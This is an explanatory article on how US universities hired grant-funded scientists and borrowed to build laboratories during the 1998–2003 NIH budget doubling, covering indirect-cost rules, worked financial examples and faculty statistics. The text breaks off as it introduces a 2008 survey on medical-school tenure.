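# How US universities hired and built during the NIH budget doubling of 1998–2003, and what followed

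## What was the NIH budget doubling, and how do US universities pay for research?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main agency for medical research. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled its yearly budget from about $13.6 billion to about $27.1 billion, a period still known in American science policy as "the doubling". (Fiscal 2003 ran from October 2002 to September 2003.) Medical schools and universities do much of the research that NIH pays for. They responded to the new money by hiring scientists whose pay depended on grants and by building laboratories, many of them with loans. After 2003 the budget hardly grew while prices kept rising, and universities still had the scientists they had hired and the laboratories they had built.

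### Where NIH's money goes

NIH consists of 27 institutes and centers, most of which specialize in a disease, an organ or a stage of life. In fiscal 2023, its own laboratories, mostly on a campus in Bethesda, Maryland, received about 11% of its budget. Nearly 82% went outside the agency as grants, contracts and other awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). These awards supported more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 hospitals, medical schools, universities and other institutions.

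The money is more concentrated than that sounds, or at least it was at the time of the doubling. Iglehart and Smith (2000), in *Medical Research Funding*, summarized a September 1999 seminar for congressional staff. One speaker, Michael Stephens, had spent 20 years on the staff of the House subcommittee that writes NIH's budget. He said the vast bulk of the money went to about 30 large institutions, such as Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Yale.

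Scientists compete for NIH grants through a process described in *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (Congressional Research Service, 2015). An applicant writes a detailed research plan, and a panel of 12 to 22 outside scientists scores it. The relevant NIH institute then funds applications roughly in order of score until it has committed all its money, with an advisory council making some adjustments at the margin. The success rate, which is the share of reviewed applications that NIH funds in a year, was 30% in fiscal 2003. A grant lasts just under four years on average, and its holder reports on progress every year but does not compete again until it ends. In any year, about three-quarters of grant holders are therefore partway through an award that NIH regards as a commitment.

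### Why Congress doubled the budget

In 1995 the House passed a resolution to cut the NIH budget by 5% and freeze it until 2002, but the Senate voted 85 to 14 to spare the agency from major cuts, as Oncology News International reported in *Senate Passes Resolution to Spare NIH From Major Cuts in Funding*.

In January 1997 Connie Mack, a Republican senator from Florida, introduced a resolution to double NIH's appropriations over five fiscal years. In his speech, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 15* (1997), he said that he had survived melanoma and his wife breast cancer. He argued that cures for many diseases were within reach if researchers had the resources, and that the country would get its money back, as it had with polio. Mack also sponsored a slower plan, Senator Phil Gramm's bill, which would have doubled the budget over ten years, to $25.5 billion by 2007, according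 to Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (spring 1997).

That spring the Senate endorsed the five-year version by 98 votes to 0. The vote expressed the "sense of the Senate" and allocated no funds. The budget plan that Congress approved in the same season implied a 15% cut in health spending in real terms by 2002, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (summer 1997).

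The increases began in fiscal 1999, when NIH received about $2 billion more than the year before. Congress appropriates NIH's money one year at a time, so supporters had to seek each increase separately. In February 2000, Senators Arlen Specter, a Republican, and Tom Harkin, a Democrat, joined eleven colleagues in seeking another $2.7 billion, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 253* (2000). The Clinton administration wanted to spread the doubling over closer to a decade. For fiscal 2001 it requested a 5.6% increase and Congress voted for 14%, according to Hollon, in *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*. George W. Bush had backed the doubling in his presidential campaign, and his administration finished it.

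The doubling won support easily, in years when the two parties agreed on little else. The columnist Daniel Greenberg, the skeptic at the 1999 seminar, attributed this to fear of disease. Lana Skirboll, who spoke for NIH, partly agreed, but also credited the agency's record and an aging population. It also helped that separate congressional subcommittees funded NIH, defense research and physics, so NIH could grow without visibly taking money from the others (Cook Deegan 2023). The AAMC, the association of US medical schools, counted the strong economy among the conditions that made the moment unusual.

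Greenberg opposed the plan. "I don't think they can handle the money they have now," he told the seminar, according to Iglehart and Smith. Stephens, by contrast, calculated that a doubled budget could cover more and larger grants, training, buildings and inflation, and still leave $5.4 billion for new ventures. Among other things, he suggested helping to build another 25 to 30 research centers as large as the biggest existing ones.

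### What Congress did after 2003

Congress passed the last installment nearly five months into fiscal 2003, and one advocate said, "We can all declare victory", as Agres reported in *Final 2003 funding*. No law specified what should come next. Mack's resolution had covered five years, and *GOP Delivers on Promise*, a Republican budget chart, labeled 2003 the "final installment" of a commitment that Congress had met.

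Some people had seen the problem coming by June 2001, when *Science* published *NIH Prays for a Soft Landing After Its Doubling Ride Ends* (2001). Although two large increases were still to come, NIH might award no more grants in 2002 than in 2001, because most of its money was already committed to existing grants.

Growth in the NIH budget slowed abruptly after the doubling. For fiscal 2004, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology and other research advocates recommended an increase of 10%, according to The Scientist's *Budget wrangling begins*. President Bush requested 2%. Current grant holders had been promised 4% a year to cover the rising cost of research, according to California Healthline's *Bush To Propose 2% Increase in NIH Funding in Fiscal Year 2004*, so the request was below the rate already promised. Congress settled on an increase of 3.2%.

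At a hearing in April 2004, Specter, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NIH, recalled that when people used to ask him what would follow doubling, he answered tripling. The record of that hearing, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2004), also contains the reasons tripling did not happen. Discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, was to grow by only 0.5 percent, and other senators complained that NIH was getting too much compared with other research agencies. Specter had just won a vote, 72 to 24, to add $1.3 billion for NIH, but its fiscal 2005 budget rose by less than $0.6 billion. The 98–0 vote of 1997 had also failed at first to produce the intended increase.

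NIH's appropriations fell slightly in fiscal 2006, their first drop since 1970. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, had said the previous summer that "we need a little while for the snake to digest the pig". The Association for Psychological Science quoted him in *NIH in the Budget Doldrums* and added that the White House left NIH out of the ten-year doubling of funding for physical science and engineering that it announced in February 2006.

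### The budget year by year

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. The last column is arithmetic on them.

| Fiscal year | Budget, $ billion | Change on previous year | Budget in 2024 prices, $ billion | Real change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | 29.9 | +3.8% |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | 33.1 | +10.8% |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | 36.5 | +10.0% |
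| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | 40.5 | +11.0% |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | 44.6 | +10.3% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | 50.2 | +12.5% |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | 50.0 | −0.5% |
| 2005 | 28.6 | +2.0% | 49.1 | −1.8% |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 | −4.5% |
| 2007 | 29.2 | +2.2% | 46.1 | −1.6% |
| 2008 | 29.6 | +1.5% | 44.7 | −3.1% |
| 2009 | 30.5 | +3.2% | 44.8 | +0.2% |

The table leaves out the extra $10.4 billion that the 2009 economic stimulus act gave NIH to spend over two years. NIH's regular budget kept losing purchasing power until 2015, when it was 22% below its 2003 level in real terms. It has never fully recovered, and the estimate for fiscal 2026 is 10% below the 2003 level.

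"In real terms" means after adjusting for inflation, and the result depends on which price index is used. The Consumer Price Index tracks the prices households pay. The table uses the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics office, compiles for NIH. This index tracks the prices of what the NIH budget buys, such as staff time, supplies and equipment, and weights each item by its share of NIH's spending, as *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* explains. It usually rises faster than general prices because research takes a lot of skilled labor, whose pay tends to rise faster than the price of ordinary goods. By the table's figures, the index rose about 18% during the doubling.

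In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), the economists Freeman and Van Reenen used both price indexes. They found that the doubling raised NIH's spending by 66% in real terms by the biomedical index, and that spending then fell from 2004 to 2007 by 6.6% by consumer prices and 10.9% by the biomedical index. The table shows a similar rise, 68%, but a smaller fall, 7.8%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Bureau updates the index every year and the two calculations use editions nearly two decades apart. By any of these figures, a budget that looked flat in dollars was shrinking in real terms. The biomedical index is the better guide to what a laboratory could afford, but the doubling itself may have caused some of the inflation in it, since Freeman and Van Reenen argue that costs climb faster when spending rises quickly.

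Sources also differ slightly on the starting point, putting the fiscal 1998 budget at $13.6 billion, $13.65 billion, $13.7 billion or "about $14 billion". Some of this is rounding. Most of the rest is due to differences in what is counted. The "program level" in the table includes money that reaches NIH outside its main appropriation, such as a separate fund for research on type 1 diabetes, while narrower counts omit it. At the program level, the budget rose by 98.7% in five years, just short of doubling.

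### The finances of one laboratory

Suppose a medical school hires a biologist who has no grant yet as an assistant professor. The school gives her a start-up package, money and equipment from its own funds to set up a laboratory. She uses it to buy a microscope and freezers, hire a technician and collect the early results she needs for a convincing grant application. The school spends this money hoping she will win grants.

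She applies to NIH for an R01, the standard grant for a single investigator's project, usually for several years. With an R01 she can run her own group instead of working in someone else's, and at a research university renewing it is often an unwritten condition of tenure, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. In 2005, scientists who won their first R01 were almost 43 on average.

Suppose she wins a grant of average size. The Congressional Research Service put the average NIH project grant, a category that includes the R01, at about $489,000 a year in fiscal 2014. About 72.5% of that, or $355,000, covered direct costs, which are the costs of the project itself. With that money she pays two or three postdocs (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts) and perhaps a graduate student, and buys the chemicals, mice and smaller instruments they use. The postdocs and students do most of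 the lab work.

Part of her own salary may also come out of the direct costs, though this varies a lot between schools. Salary that the institution guarantees from its own funds is called hard money, and salary that lasts only as long as the outside grants that pay it is called soft money. Our biologist might have half of each. A colleague on the research track, hired mainly to do research and usually without tenure, may be paid mostly with soft money. In 2010 Francis Collins, then NIH's director, complained that universities were "allowing faculty members to obtain all their income from federal research grants".

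The other 27.5% of the grant, about $134,000, reimburses her school for indirect costs. These are the shared costs of buildings, heating, accounting and administration, which would be impractical to itemize for each project. The school receives this money as a percentage of most direct costs, at a rate negotiated with the government.

The building has to exist before any of this can start. A school can pay for it with gifts, state money or savings, or it can borrow. If it borrows, it owes debt service, the yearly payments of interest and principal, often for decades. Indirect-cost payments can cover some of that, as long as the scientists in the building keep winning grants.

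After about four years, the biologist's R01 ends and she applies for a renewal. If NIH turns her down, the school may offer bridge funding, its own money to keep the laboratory going while she revises and resubmits the application. The hard-money half of her salary continues, but her postdocs and the research-track colleague have no such guarantee.

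## Why did the grant rules encourage hiring on grant salaries and borrowing to build?

The biologist's school collects payments for indirect costs equal to roughly 38% of her grant's direct costs. Under the rules for calculating these payments, a school could collect more by moving salaries onto grants or by borrowing to build laboratories.

At the time of the doubling, those rules were in Circular A-21, which the Bureau of the Budget (now the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, part of the White House) first issued in 1958. Instead of following them, NIH at first paid a flat 8% on top of each grant, later up to 15% and then up to 20%, and universities complained that NIH research was costing them money. Congress lifted the limit in 1966, and NIH has paid negotiated rates ever since, according to *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025).

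### How a university gets its rate

Most universities negotiate with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. The calculation appears in the HHS negotiators' manual, *Review Guide for Long-Form University Facilities & Administrative Cost Proposals* (2001), and more plainly in *University Facilities and Administrative Costs* (2002), a guide from COGR, an association of research universities.

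The university first sorts its shared costs into pools. The facilities pools cover depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on loans, operation and maintenance (electricity, cleaning, repairs, security), and libraries. The administrative pools cover everything from the president's office and payroll to departmental secretaries and the grants office. Some costs, including alcohol, lobbying and fund-raising, cannot go into any pool.

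Next, the university divides each pool of costs among its activities, mainly teaching and research. It usually divides building costs by floor area. Surveyors record what people do in each room. A room used only for research counts entirely as research, while a shared room is split according to the pay, or the number, of the people who work there on each activity. The university divides general administration costs according to how much each activity spends, and library costs according to who uses the library.

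Last comes the number to divide by, which has the ungainly name of modified total direct costs. It includes research salaries and benefits, supplies, travel and the first $25,000 of each subcontract. It leaves out equipment, tuition and building work, because these are poor guides to how much a project uses the shared services. A $500,000 microscope does not need ten times as much payroll administration as a $50,000 one. The rate is then:

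**indirect-cost rate = indirect costs assigned to research ÷ modified total direct costs of research**

Since October 1991, OMB has capped the administrative part of the indirect cost rate at 26% of modified total direct costs. It introduced the cap after congressional hearings that year on what universities were charging, and it did not cap the facilities part.

A hypothetical university has $200 million of modified total direct costs and attributes $47 million of its facilities costs and $56 million of its administrative costs to research. The facilities part of its rate would be 23.5%. Administration would add 28%, but the cap limits that to 26%, so the university would get a total rate of 49.5% and pay the other $4 million of administration itself. These proportions are typical of the period. Among 150 major research universities in 2000, COGR found a median facilities rate of 23.5% and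 a median administrative cost of 28.3%, and 120 of the universities had negotiated an administrative rate of exactly 26%.

A university at the administrative cap could still raise its overall rate by building laboratories, but not by hiring more accountants. COGR cites figures from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, showing that the average administrative rate fell from 27.3% to 25.2% between 1988 and 1999, while the average facilities rate rose from 23.2% to 25.4%. Relabeling could in principle explain some of this shift, but the 1991 rules forbade universities to move costs from capped pools to uncapped ones.

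A university with a negotiated rate of 50% can receive less than that on an NIH grant, because equipment and large subcontracts carry little or no overhead and most training grants still pay 8%. Across some 350 institutions, Azoulay and colleagues found that negotiated rates averaged 58% but actual payments averaged 42% of direct costs, which is close to the biologist's 38%.

### When buildings and loans entered the formula

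The government reimburses a university for a building through depreciation, which spreads the cost over the building's useful life. Until the doubling years, many universities used a simpler version called the "use allowance", a flat 2% of the building's cost each year.

The start of these payments is hard to date. A worked example in HHS's manual shows use allowances on a building beginning in 1960, so the payments are probably about as old as the circular. They can't have made much difference to NIH grants before 1966, though, because until then NIH paid a capped percentage regardless of what the building had cost.

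Universities could charge grants for interest on buildings acquired or completed on or after July 1, 1982. Judging by the amendment list in OMB (1997), OMB made this change later that month and applied it retroactively by about three weeks.

NIH helped pay for university laboratories in its early years, but the federal government has provided no significant money for constructing university research buildings since 1970. Universities therefore had to raise the full cost of a new building up front and try to recover it afterwards.

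The 1982 rule also made borrowing more attractive than paying cash, even for universities that had the cash. As COGR pointed out, the government reimburses interest on a loan but gives nothing equivalent to a university that uses its own money. Suppose a university pays for a building with $100 million from its endowment, the invested fund that helps pay its yearly expenses. It can charge the government for depreciation on the building, but not for the investment income it has given up. If it borrows the $100 million instead, it keeps that income and can charge the government for interest as well as depreciation.

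OMB added several checks in the 1990s:

- From 1991, the 99 largest recipients of federal research money had to spend what they received for depreciation on acquiring or improving research facilities, or set it aside to do so within five years.
- From 1996, a university had to compare leasing with buying before it acquired a facility costing more than $500,000. It also had to analyze the cash flow on any loan above $1 million, unless it put up at least a quarter of the price itself.
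- In 1998, OMB (1998) introduced a review of whether the cost of research buildings above $10 million was reasonable.

MIT (2003) called these requirements "overly complicated and unnecessary" and wanted OMB to drop or simplify them. The requirements dealt with the price of a building, the terms of the loan and the use of the proceeds. None of MIT's complaints concerned the more likely problem, that there would be too few grants to fill the building. The 1991 rule also required large universities to spend their reimbursement for old laboratories on new or better ones.

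### Moving a salary onto a grant

Suppose a medical school with a 50% indirect cost rate pays a professor $100,000 a year from its own funds for the time he spends on research. If he wins a grant that pays this salary instead, the school can spend that $100,000 on other things. His salary also now counts among the grant's direct costs, so the school collects another $50,000 a year in indirect costs, which leaves it $150,000 a year better off on paper.

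The $50,000 reimburses real costs, however, so it is not profit. The school gains only if its existing laboratory and offices have room to spare. In that case, these costs hardly change when the professor's salary moves to the grant, and the school can use nearly all of the $50,000 to pay bills it would have owed anyway. If the school hires another scientist and has to find her a laboratory, its costs rise along with its receipts.

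When a university takes on more federal research, its indirect costs may rise by more than its overhead payments. RAND estimated that universities recovered between 70% and 90% of the indirect costs of federal projects. At those rates, a university that expanded to collect overhead would lose money on it.

The school collects extra overhead only if the grant grows to cover the professor's salary. If NIH awards the same total as before, the $100,000 salary takes the place of a technician or a couple of postdocs, whose pay would have carried the same 50% overhead. The school still saves the $100,000, but the laboratory has fewer people to do the work.

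So the incentive reliably includes the $100,000 in salary but may not include the $50,000 in overhead. Even without the overhead, a school that got NIH to pay its professors saved money, which it could use to hire more of them.

### Borrowing for a building

For example, a medical school borrows $100 million at 5% to build a laboratory and repays it over 30 years in equal yearly payments of about $6.5 million. In the first year, $5.0 million of the payment is interest and $1.5 million is principal.

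The rules allow interest and depreciation as costs but do not reimburse repayments of principal. If a $100 million building has a useful life of 40 years, depreciation is $2.5 million a year. With $5 million of interest, the allowable cost in the first year is $7.5 million, which is $1 million more than the school owes its lenders that year.

The school can recover only the part that belongs to federally funded research. If that research occupies 80% of the space, the school recovers $6.0 million, and if it occupies 50%, $3.75 million. The table also shows two extreme cases and a later year, when the school has paid off about a third of the loan.

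| Space with federally funded research | Recovered in year 1, $ million | Left for the school to pay, year 1 | Recovered in year 16, $ million | Left for the school to pay, year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5 | surplus of 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| None | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

While the school is repaying the loan, its own contribution is smallest in the first year. The interest shrinks as the school pays down the loan, and so does the reimbursement, but the yearly payment stays the same. At 80% occupancy, the school's contribution more than triples by year 16. The school is still reimbursed for depreciation for ten years after the last loan payment. Over the whole 40 years, it pays its lenders $195 million. The allowable costs also add up to $195 million, of which it recovers 80%, or $156 million. The school never makes a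 profit on the building, but it gets a $100 million laboratory for $39 million of its own money spread over decades, provided that the grants keep coming.

In a real case, the school would also have to heat and clean the building, and it could charge for research's share of those costs. It would lose a little of the interest reimbursement under the 1996 cash-flow rule because it put none of its own money toward the building's price.

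A university has one main overhead rate for research on its campus, so the cost of a new building goes into the overhead on everyone's grants, including those of scientists who work in old buildings. For the invented university with $200 million of direct costs, an extra $6.0 million would add three percentage points to the rate. But since 1996 federal agencies have had to keep paying the rate in force when a grant began until the scientist competes to renew it. Grants last nearly four years on average, so the higher rate would take about that long to reach all of them, and the university would have to make loan payments in the meantime.

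### Alberts's argument about incentives

The biochemist Bruce Alberts described both incentives in a 2010 *Science* editorial, *Overbuilding Research Capacity*. He wrote that a university that pays its professors itself is "doubly disadvantaged", because it spends its own money and forgoes the overhead that a grant-paid salary would bring. NIH also repays the cost of new buildings as they depreciate. Anyone at a university who wants it to expand can therefore argue that the government will eventually pay for most of the cost of both the scientists and the laboratories.

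According to Alberts, this argument had persuaded many institutions to build "on spec", borrowing money and hoping to win enough grants to repay it. But the NIH budget could not grow fast enough to fill every new building, so each institution was counting on its scientists to outcompete those elsewhere. He compared the result to an arms race and thought NIH should make universities commit more of their own money before they expanded.

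In *The writing on the wall* (2013), the pharmacologist Henry Bourne applied the same two points from Alberts to how a university spends its own money. The university collects less overhead if it spends that money on a professor's salary, but can reclaim some of what it spends on a laboratory. Until the rules changed, he wrote, institutions "would be crazy not to" put scarce funds into buildings rather than people.

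The two worked examples show why a dean could find a building much more attractive than guaranteed salaries. With 80% of its space in use for federal research, the $100 million building costs the school $0.5 million of its own money in the first year. The same amount would pay five professors $100,000 each for their research time, and if grants could have paid them instead, the school would also forgo $250,000 in overhead. This comparison understates the case for guaranteeing salaries, because the building gets more expensive every year and the overhead is not all gain, but it is roughly how the choice would have looked in a budget meeting in 2000.

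Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues repeated this argument in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014). In a passage quoted on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, they said the government let universities include debt service in their indirect costs. Strictly, universities could include interest and depreciation. The gap between debt service and these costs grows each year, which matters to a school's finances but does little to weaken the argument.

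A bigger weakness is that all this is reasoning about incentives, and neither Alberts nor Bourne measured how many buildings or soft-money positions the rules produced. The rules were also old by 1998. Universities had been able to charge interest for 16 years, and NIH had paid part of some professors' salaries since the 1950s. Rules that hardly changed cannot explain a sudden burst of building. More plausibly, they made expansion cheap for any university that expected to win more grants, and the doubling led many universities to expect that.

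In *The Crisis in Extramural Funding*, published by the American Association of University Professors, Joel Norris, a climate scientist at the University of California, San Diego, explained why the expansion had no natural stopping point. When scientists ask the government only for summer pay and a few assistants, the number of professorships and the amount of state-built space limit how much they can request. Norris described research centers that planned to pay every salary from grants and repay the cost of their buildings from indirect-cost payments, and there is no limit to how many such centers universities can start. He added that these centers often needed bailouts.

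### Universities as shopping malls

In *The Endless Frontier*, the economist Paula Stephan (2013) writes that American universities have come to resemble high-end shopping malls. The university puts up an attractive building and rents space in it to scientists. They pay the rent from their grants, partly as indirect costs and partly by taking over their own salaries. A start-up package helps a new scientist set up a laboratory. In a 2003 survey, the package averaged about $403,000 for an assistant professor of biology, several times the starting salary. After about three years, the scientist has to find the money to keep the laboratory running. Some scientists have no guaranteed pay, and in effect pay for the opportunity to work at the university.

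A mall owner who expects business to boom builds more shops. In a shorter version for the economics site VoxEU, Stephan argued that the model encourages universities to overbuild, especially in fields such as biomedicine where funding is large and people expect it to grow.

The mall comparison does not extend to profit. A mall owner can raise the rent when shop space is scarce and keep the difference, but a university can charge only its costs and does not recover all of them, so it subsidizes the research it houses. By Stephan's own figures, the share of academic research spending that universities covered themselves rose from 8.1% in 1963 to 20.4% in 2009.

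Stephan suggests that universities seek more grants for the sake of reputation. Rankings count federal research money, and so does the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, when it considers members. Norris agrees about prestige and adds a budgetary reason. Universities can spend indirect-cost payments as they like. Administrators tend to treat these payments as "free" and use them to fill this year's budget gap, although the buildings that earned them will need repairs later. He thought federally funded research broke even at best. Even if research loses money over the long run, more of it can make next year's budget easier to balance.

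### Who pays for an empty building?

Arthur Bienenstock and Ann Arvin, two administrators at Stanford, and David Korn of Harvard Medical School replied to Alberts's editorial in *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They disputed that there was too much laboratory space. They also said that the arrangement Alberts disliked was a good bargain for the government, because institutions "take on all the financial risk". A university builds the laboratory, hires the scientists and pays for their start-up packages before it knows whether they will win grants. The government owes nothing to any particular building or payroll, so it can fund the best proposals. Without reimbursement, they argued, few universities could afford to build.

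The rules support their claim about the empty building. HHS told its negotiators not to count a building until people were using it. If a building later fell idle for reasons the university could not have foreseen, the university could keep charging the costs for a reasonable period, ordinarily no more than a year. After that, it had to cover the costs itself, which are $6.5 million a year in the bottom row of the table.

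When a research building is underused but still occupied, the government may bear some of the risk. Suppose the invented university loses a tenth of its research funding, but its scientists keep working in the same laboratories with less money. The rooms still count as research space, so the facilities pool stays at $47 million but is now divided by $180 million instead of $200 million. At the next negotiation, the facilities rate can rise from 23.5% to 26.1%. COGR described this effect in general terms, saying that the rate rises when research shrinks and the shared costs do not. Federal negotiators knew about it too, and HHS advised them to look for departments with a lot of research space but little research pay, since the university might have misclassified the space. To the extent that negotiators allow the increase, the government shares the cost of underused laboratories and has less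 money left for new grants.

Both sides thought the universities were taking a huge risk, and that was Alberts's complaint. They disagree about whether the risk made universities careful. It should have, if each one judged its chances soundly. But a university could make a sensible forecast of its own success and still be wrong because a hundred others had made the same forecast, and the reimbursement rules didn't require any of them to take the others into account.

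### A warning from 1960, and the test that followed

The problems with soft money were known long before the doubling. In 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers, led by the chemist Glenn Seaborg, published a report on universities and the federal government. The Seaborg report supported federal funding. According to Stephan, it recommended higher indirect-cost rates and federal help with the salaries of new faculty. It also called for twice as many first-rate research centers as the 15 to 20 the country had.

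But the panel wanted salary support that would let universities make long-term commitments. It warned against arrangements in which "a professor becomes partly or wholly responsible for raising his own salary". It also warned that a university would create a "second-class citizenry" among its faculty if it made permanent appointments based on particular federal projects and took no responsibility when the money ran out.

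The government rejected general salary support and instead paid salaries through individual grants, the approach the panel had warned about. The National Science Foundation, the other main federal funder of university science, resisted paying professors during the academic year until 1960. By the end of the decade, NIH was regularly paying tenured professors, and in 1968–69 almost half of all medical school faculty received some of their salary from the federal government.

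University administrators connected with the Seaborg report admitted that they would be in difficulty if the government backed away, but they dismissed the possibility. They were right for eight years. Federal spending on university research nearly quadrupled in real terms between 1958 and 1968. It then fell by 6% in four years, and in 1978 it was only 5% above its 1968 level.

Universities got through the decade partly by raising their own spending on research by 55%. Industry's spending rose by almost 70%, from a smaller base. Much of the remaining burden fell on young scientists. The National Science Foundation halved the number of its graduate fellowships, and NIH cut its training places by nearly a quarter. The yearly number of new science and engineering doctorates started to fall in 1972 and did not regain its peak until 1987, though the end of draft deferments for graduate students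 also contributed to the decline. Yet the number of universities awarding these doctorates kept growing. Newer universities could easily hire good scientists in a bad job market, and those scientists then lobbied for doctoral programs.

Anyone planning an expansion in 1998 could have learned from the 1970s that federal research money can stop growing for a decade, even soon after sensible people have ruled that out. But universities had less to lose then. They could not yet bill the government for interest on construction loans, and until about 1970 the government had helped pay for laboratories directly, so they had less reason to borrow. By the time of the doubling, a medical school could depend on the same grants for both its scientists' salaries and its loan payments.

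## How many researchers were hired, and how much of their pay came from grants?

Academic medical centers expanded their research as the NIH budget doubled, according to *Sustaining the Engine of U.S. Biomedical Discovery* (Heinig, Krakower and colleagues, 2007). Faculty counts support this, but they show a smaller surge than a 68% real increase in the budget might suggest. Medical schools had been adding faculty for decades before 1998, and many of the new hires mainly treated patients.

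### Faculty numbers before the doubling

In medical schools, basic science departments, such as biochemistry and physiology, teach students and do laboratory research. Clinical departments, such as surgery and internal medicine, also treat patients. The table's figures come from the AAMC's *Growth of Ph.D. Faculty in Clinical Departments of U.S. Medical Schools, 1981-1999*, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

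| Full-time faculty | 1981 | 1999 | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in basic science departments | 6,899 | 9,714 | 41% | 1.9% |
| PhDs in clinical departments | 5,657 | 12,141 | 115% | 4.3% |
| MD-PhDs in clinical departments | 1,493 | 3,938 | 164% | 5.5% |
| MDs in clinical departments | 27,206 | 52,942 | 95% | 3.8% |

Teaching doesn't explain this growth, since the numbers of medical schools and medical students hardly changed over the same years, as the AAMC noted.

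By 1999 more PhDs worked in clinical departments than in basic science departments. This makes research hiring hard to separate from clinical hiring, because a new member of a department of medicine might be a cardiologist with a full clinic or a molecular biologist who never sees a patient. The AAMC suggested several reasons for the shift. Some clinical departments wanted their own laboratory programs, and physicians under pressure to earn money from patients may have left more of the research to PhDs. Universities were also producing plenty of new PhDs to hire.

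### Faculty numbers during and after the doubling

US medical schools had 104,949 full-time faculty in the 2001–02 academic year, partway through the doubling, according to *Educational Programs in US Medical Schools, 2001-2002*, which used a questionnaire that all 125 schools answered. That was 2.4% more than two years earlier, although the NIH budget grew by 22% in real terms between fiscal 2000 and 2002. Basic science departments had 18,298 of these faculty, up 3.8%, and clinical departments had 86,651, up 2.1%.

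Basic science departments grew by an average of 1.9% a year, the same rate at which their PhD faculty had grown since 1981, but growth varied widely by field. In two years, genetics departments grew by 35% and neuroscience departments by 59%, while anatomy shrank by 9% and biochemistry by 4%. The survey did not establish why. Schools may have been hiring in the fields where they expected the most grants, though some of the change could also have come from reorganizing or renaming departments.

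*Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* has the best figure for the end of the doubling. The number of PhDs on medical school faculties rose by 48% between 1993 and its peak in 2004, then fell by 1% by 2006. The article links the 48% to the doubling, but that growth is measured from 1993, five years before the doubling began. In the AAMC's table, PhD faculty in the two kinds of department together grew by 3.1% a year from 1981 to 1999. At that rate, they would have grown by 40% between 1993 and 2004. By this estimate, medical schools had about 5% more PhDs (roughly 1,400 people) in 2004 than they would have had if the earlier trend had continued.

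That estimate is crude because it combines two sets of figures that may define faculty differently, and it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the doubling. It might not have, because NIH had been paying for much of that trend too. NIH's budget grew by 9% a year from 1970 to 1999, according to *Expansion fever and soft money plague the biomedical research enterprise* (Bourne, 2018). PhD numbers stopped growing almost as soon as the budget did, which suggests that grants had been driving the hiring. The doubling probably prolonged an old expansion and sped it up a little.

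The faculty counts also leave out most people who work in laboratories. A professor with a second grant can hire more postdocs and technicians without adding anyone to the faculty.

### How much of the growth was in patient care?

Medical schools kept hiring after the doubling, but mostly in clinical departments. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of physicians on their full-time faculties rose by 28.4%, according to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*. Almost all of that growth was in clinical faculty whose only doctorate was an MD, and basic science departments hardly grew. The NIH budget was below its 2003 level in real terms throughout those years, so grants are unlikely to explain the growth.

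In her presidential address to the American Society for Clinical Investigation, Nancy Andrews of Duke University said that faculty growth had leveled off with the NIH budget, but that schools were now hiring full-time clinicians solely to treat more patients, and she called them "clinician non-teachers" (Andrews 2009). Clinical departments' share of full-time faculty rose from 83% in 2001–02 to 89% in 2022 (172,549 of 193,896), according to the AAMC's *U.S. Medical School Faculty by Rank and Department, 2022*.

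The share of full-time faculty with NIH funding fell from 11.9% in 1970 (2,881 of 24,311) to 8.9% in 2022 (18,320 of 205,379), according to *Demographic trends and disparities among NIH-funded medical school faculty in the US*. The number with funding rose more than sixfold, but the rest of the faculty grew faster, so the total number of faculty is a poor guide to how many researchers depended on NIH.

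The two totals given here for 2022 differ by about 11,500 people, or 6%. That gap is larger than the growth medical schools reported over two years of the doubling. The AAMC warns in *U.S. Medical School Faculty* that its faculty roster, the source of many of these figures, may not match official counts.

Estimates for basic science vary even more. In *Two decades of little change* (2020), Bennett, Salinas and colleagues used the roster to count 14,047 basic science faculty in 1998. The schools' own questionnaires imply a total of about 17,600 roughly a year later. The AAMC's figure for 1999 is 9,714, but it covers only PhDs and treats every pathology department as clinical. Comparing one source's 1998 figure with another's 2002 figure could show a hiring boom that never happened. Bennett and colleagues found 18,601 basic science faculty in 2018, an increase of 1.4% a year over two decades.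 Andrews described basic science numbers as almost flat since the 1970s, which is a slight overstatement, but they certainly grew slowly.

None of these counts separates tenured professors from research-track faculty, so they can't show how many of the people hired during the doubling had jobs that depended on grants.

### What does tenure guarantee at a medical school?

Tenure traditionally protects a professor's academic freedom and provides enough economic security to make the profession attractive. At medical schools, it often doesn't provide that security. In 2008 the AAMC surveyed all 126 accredited US medical schools about their policies. All of them answered, and the AAMC published the results in *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (2010).

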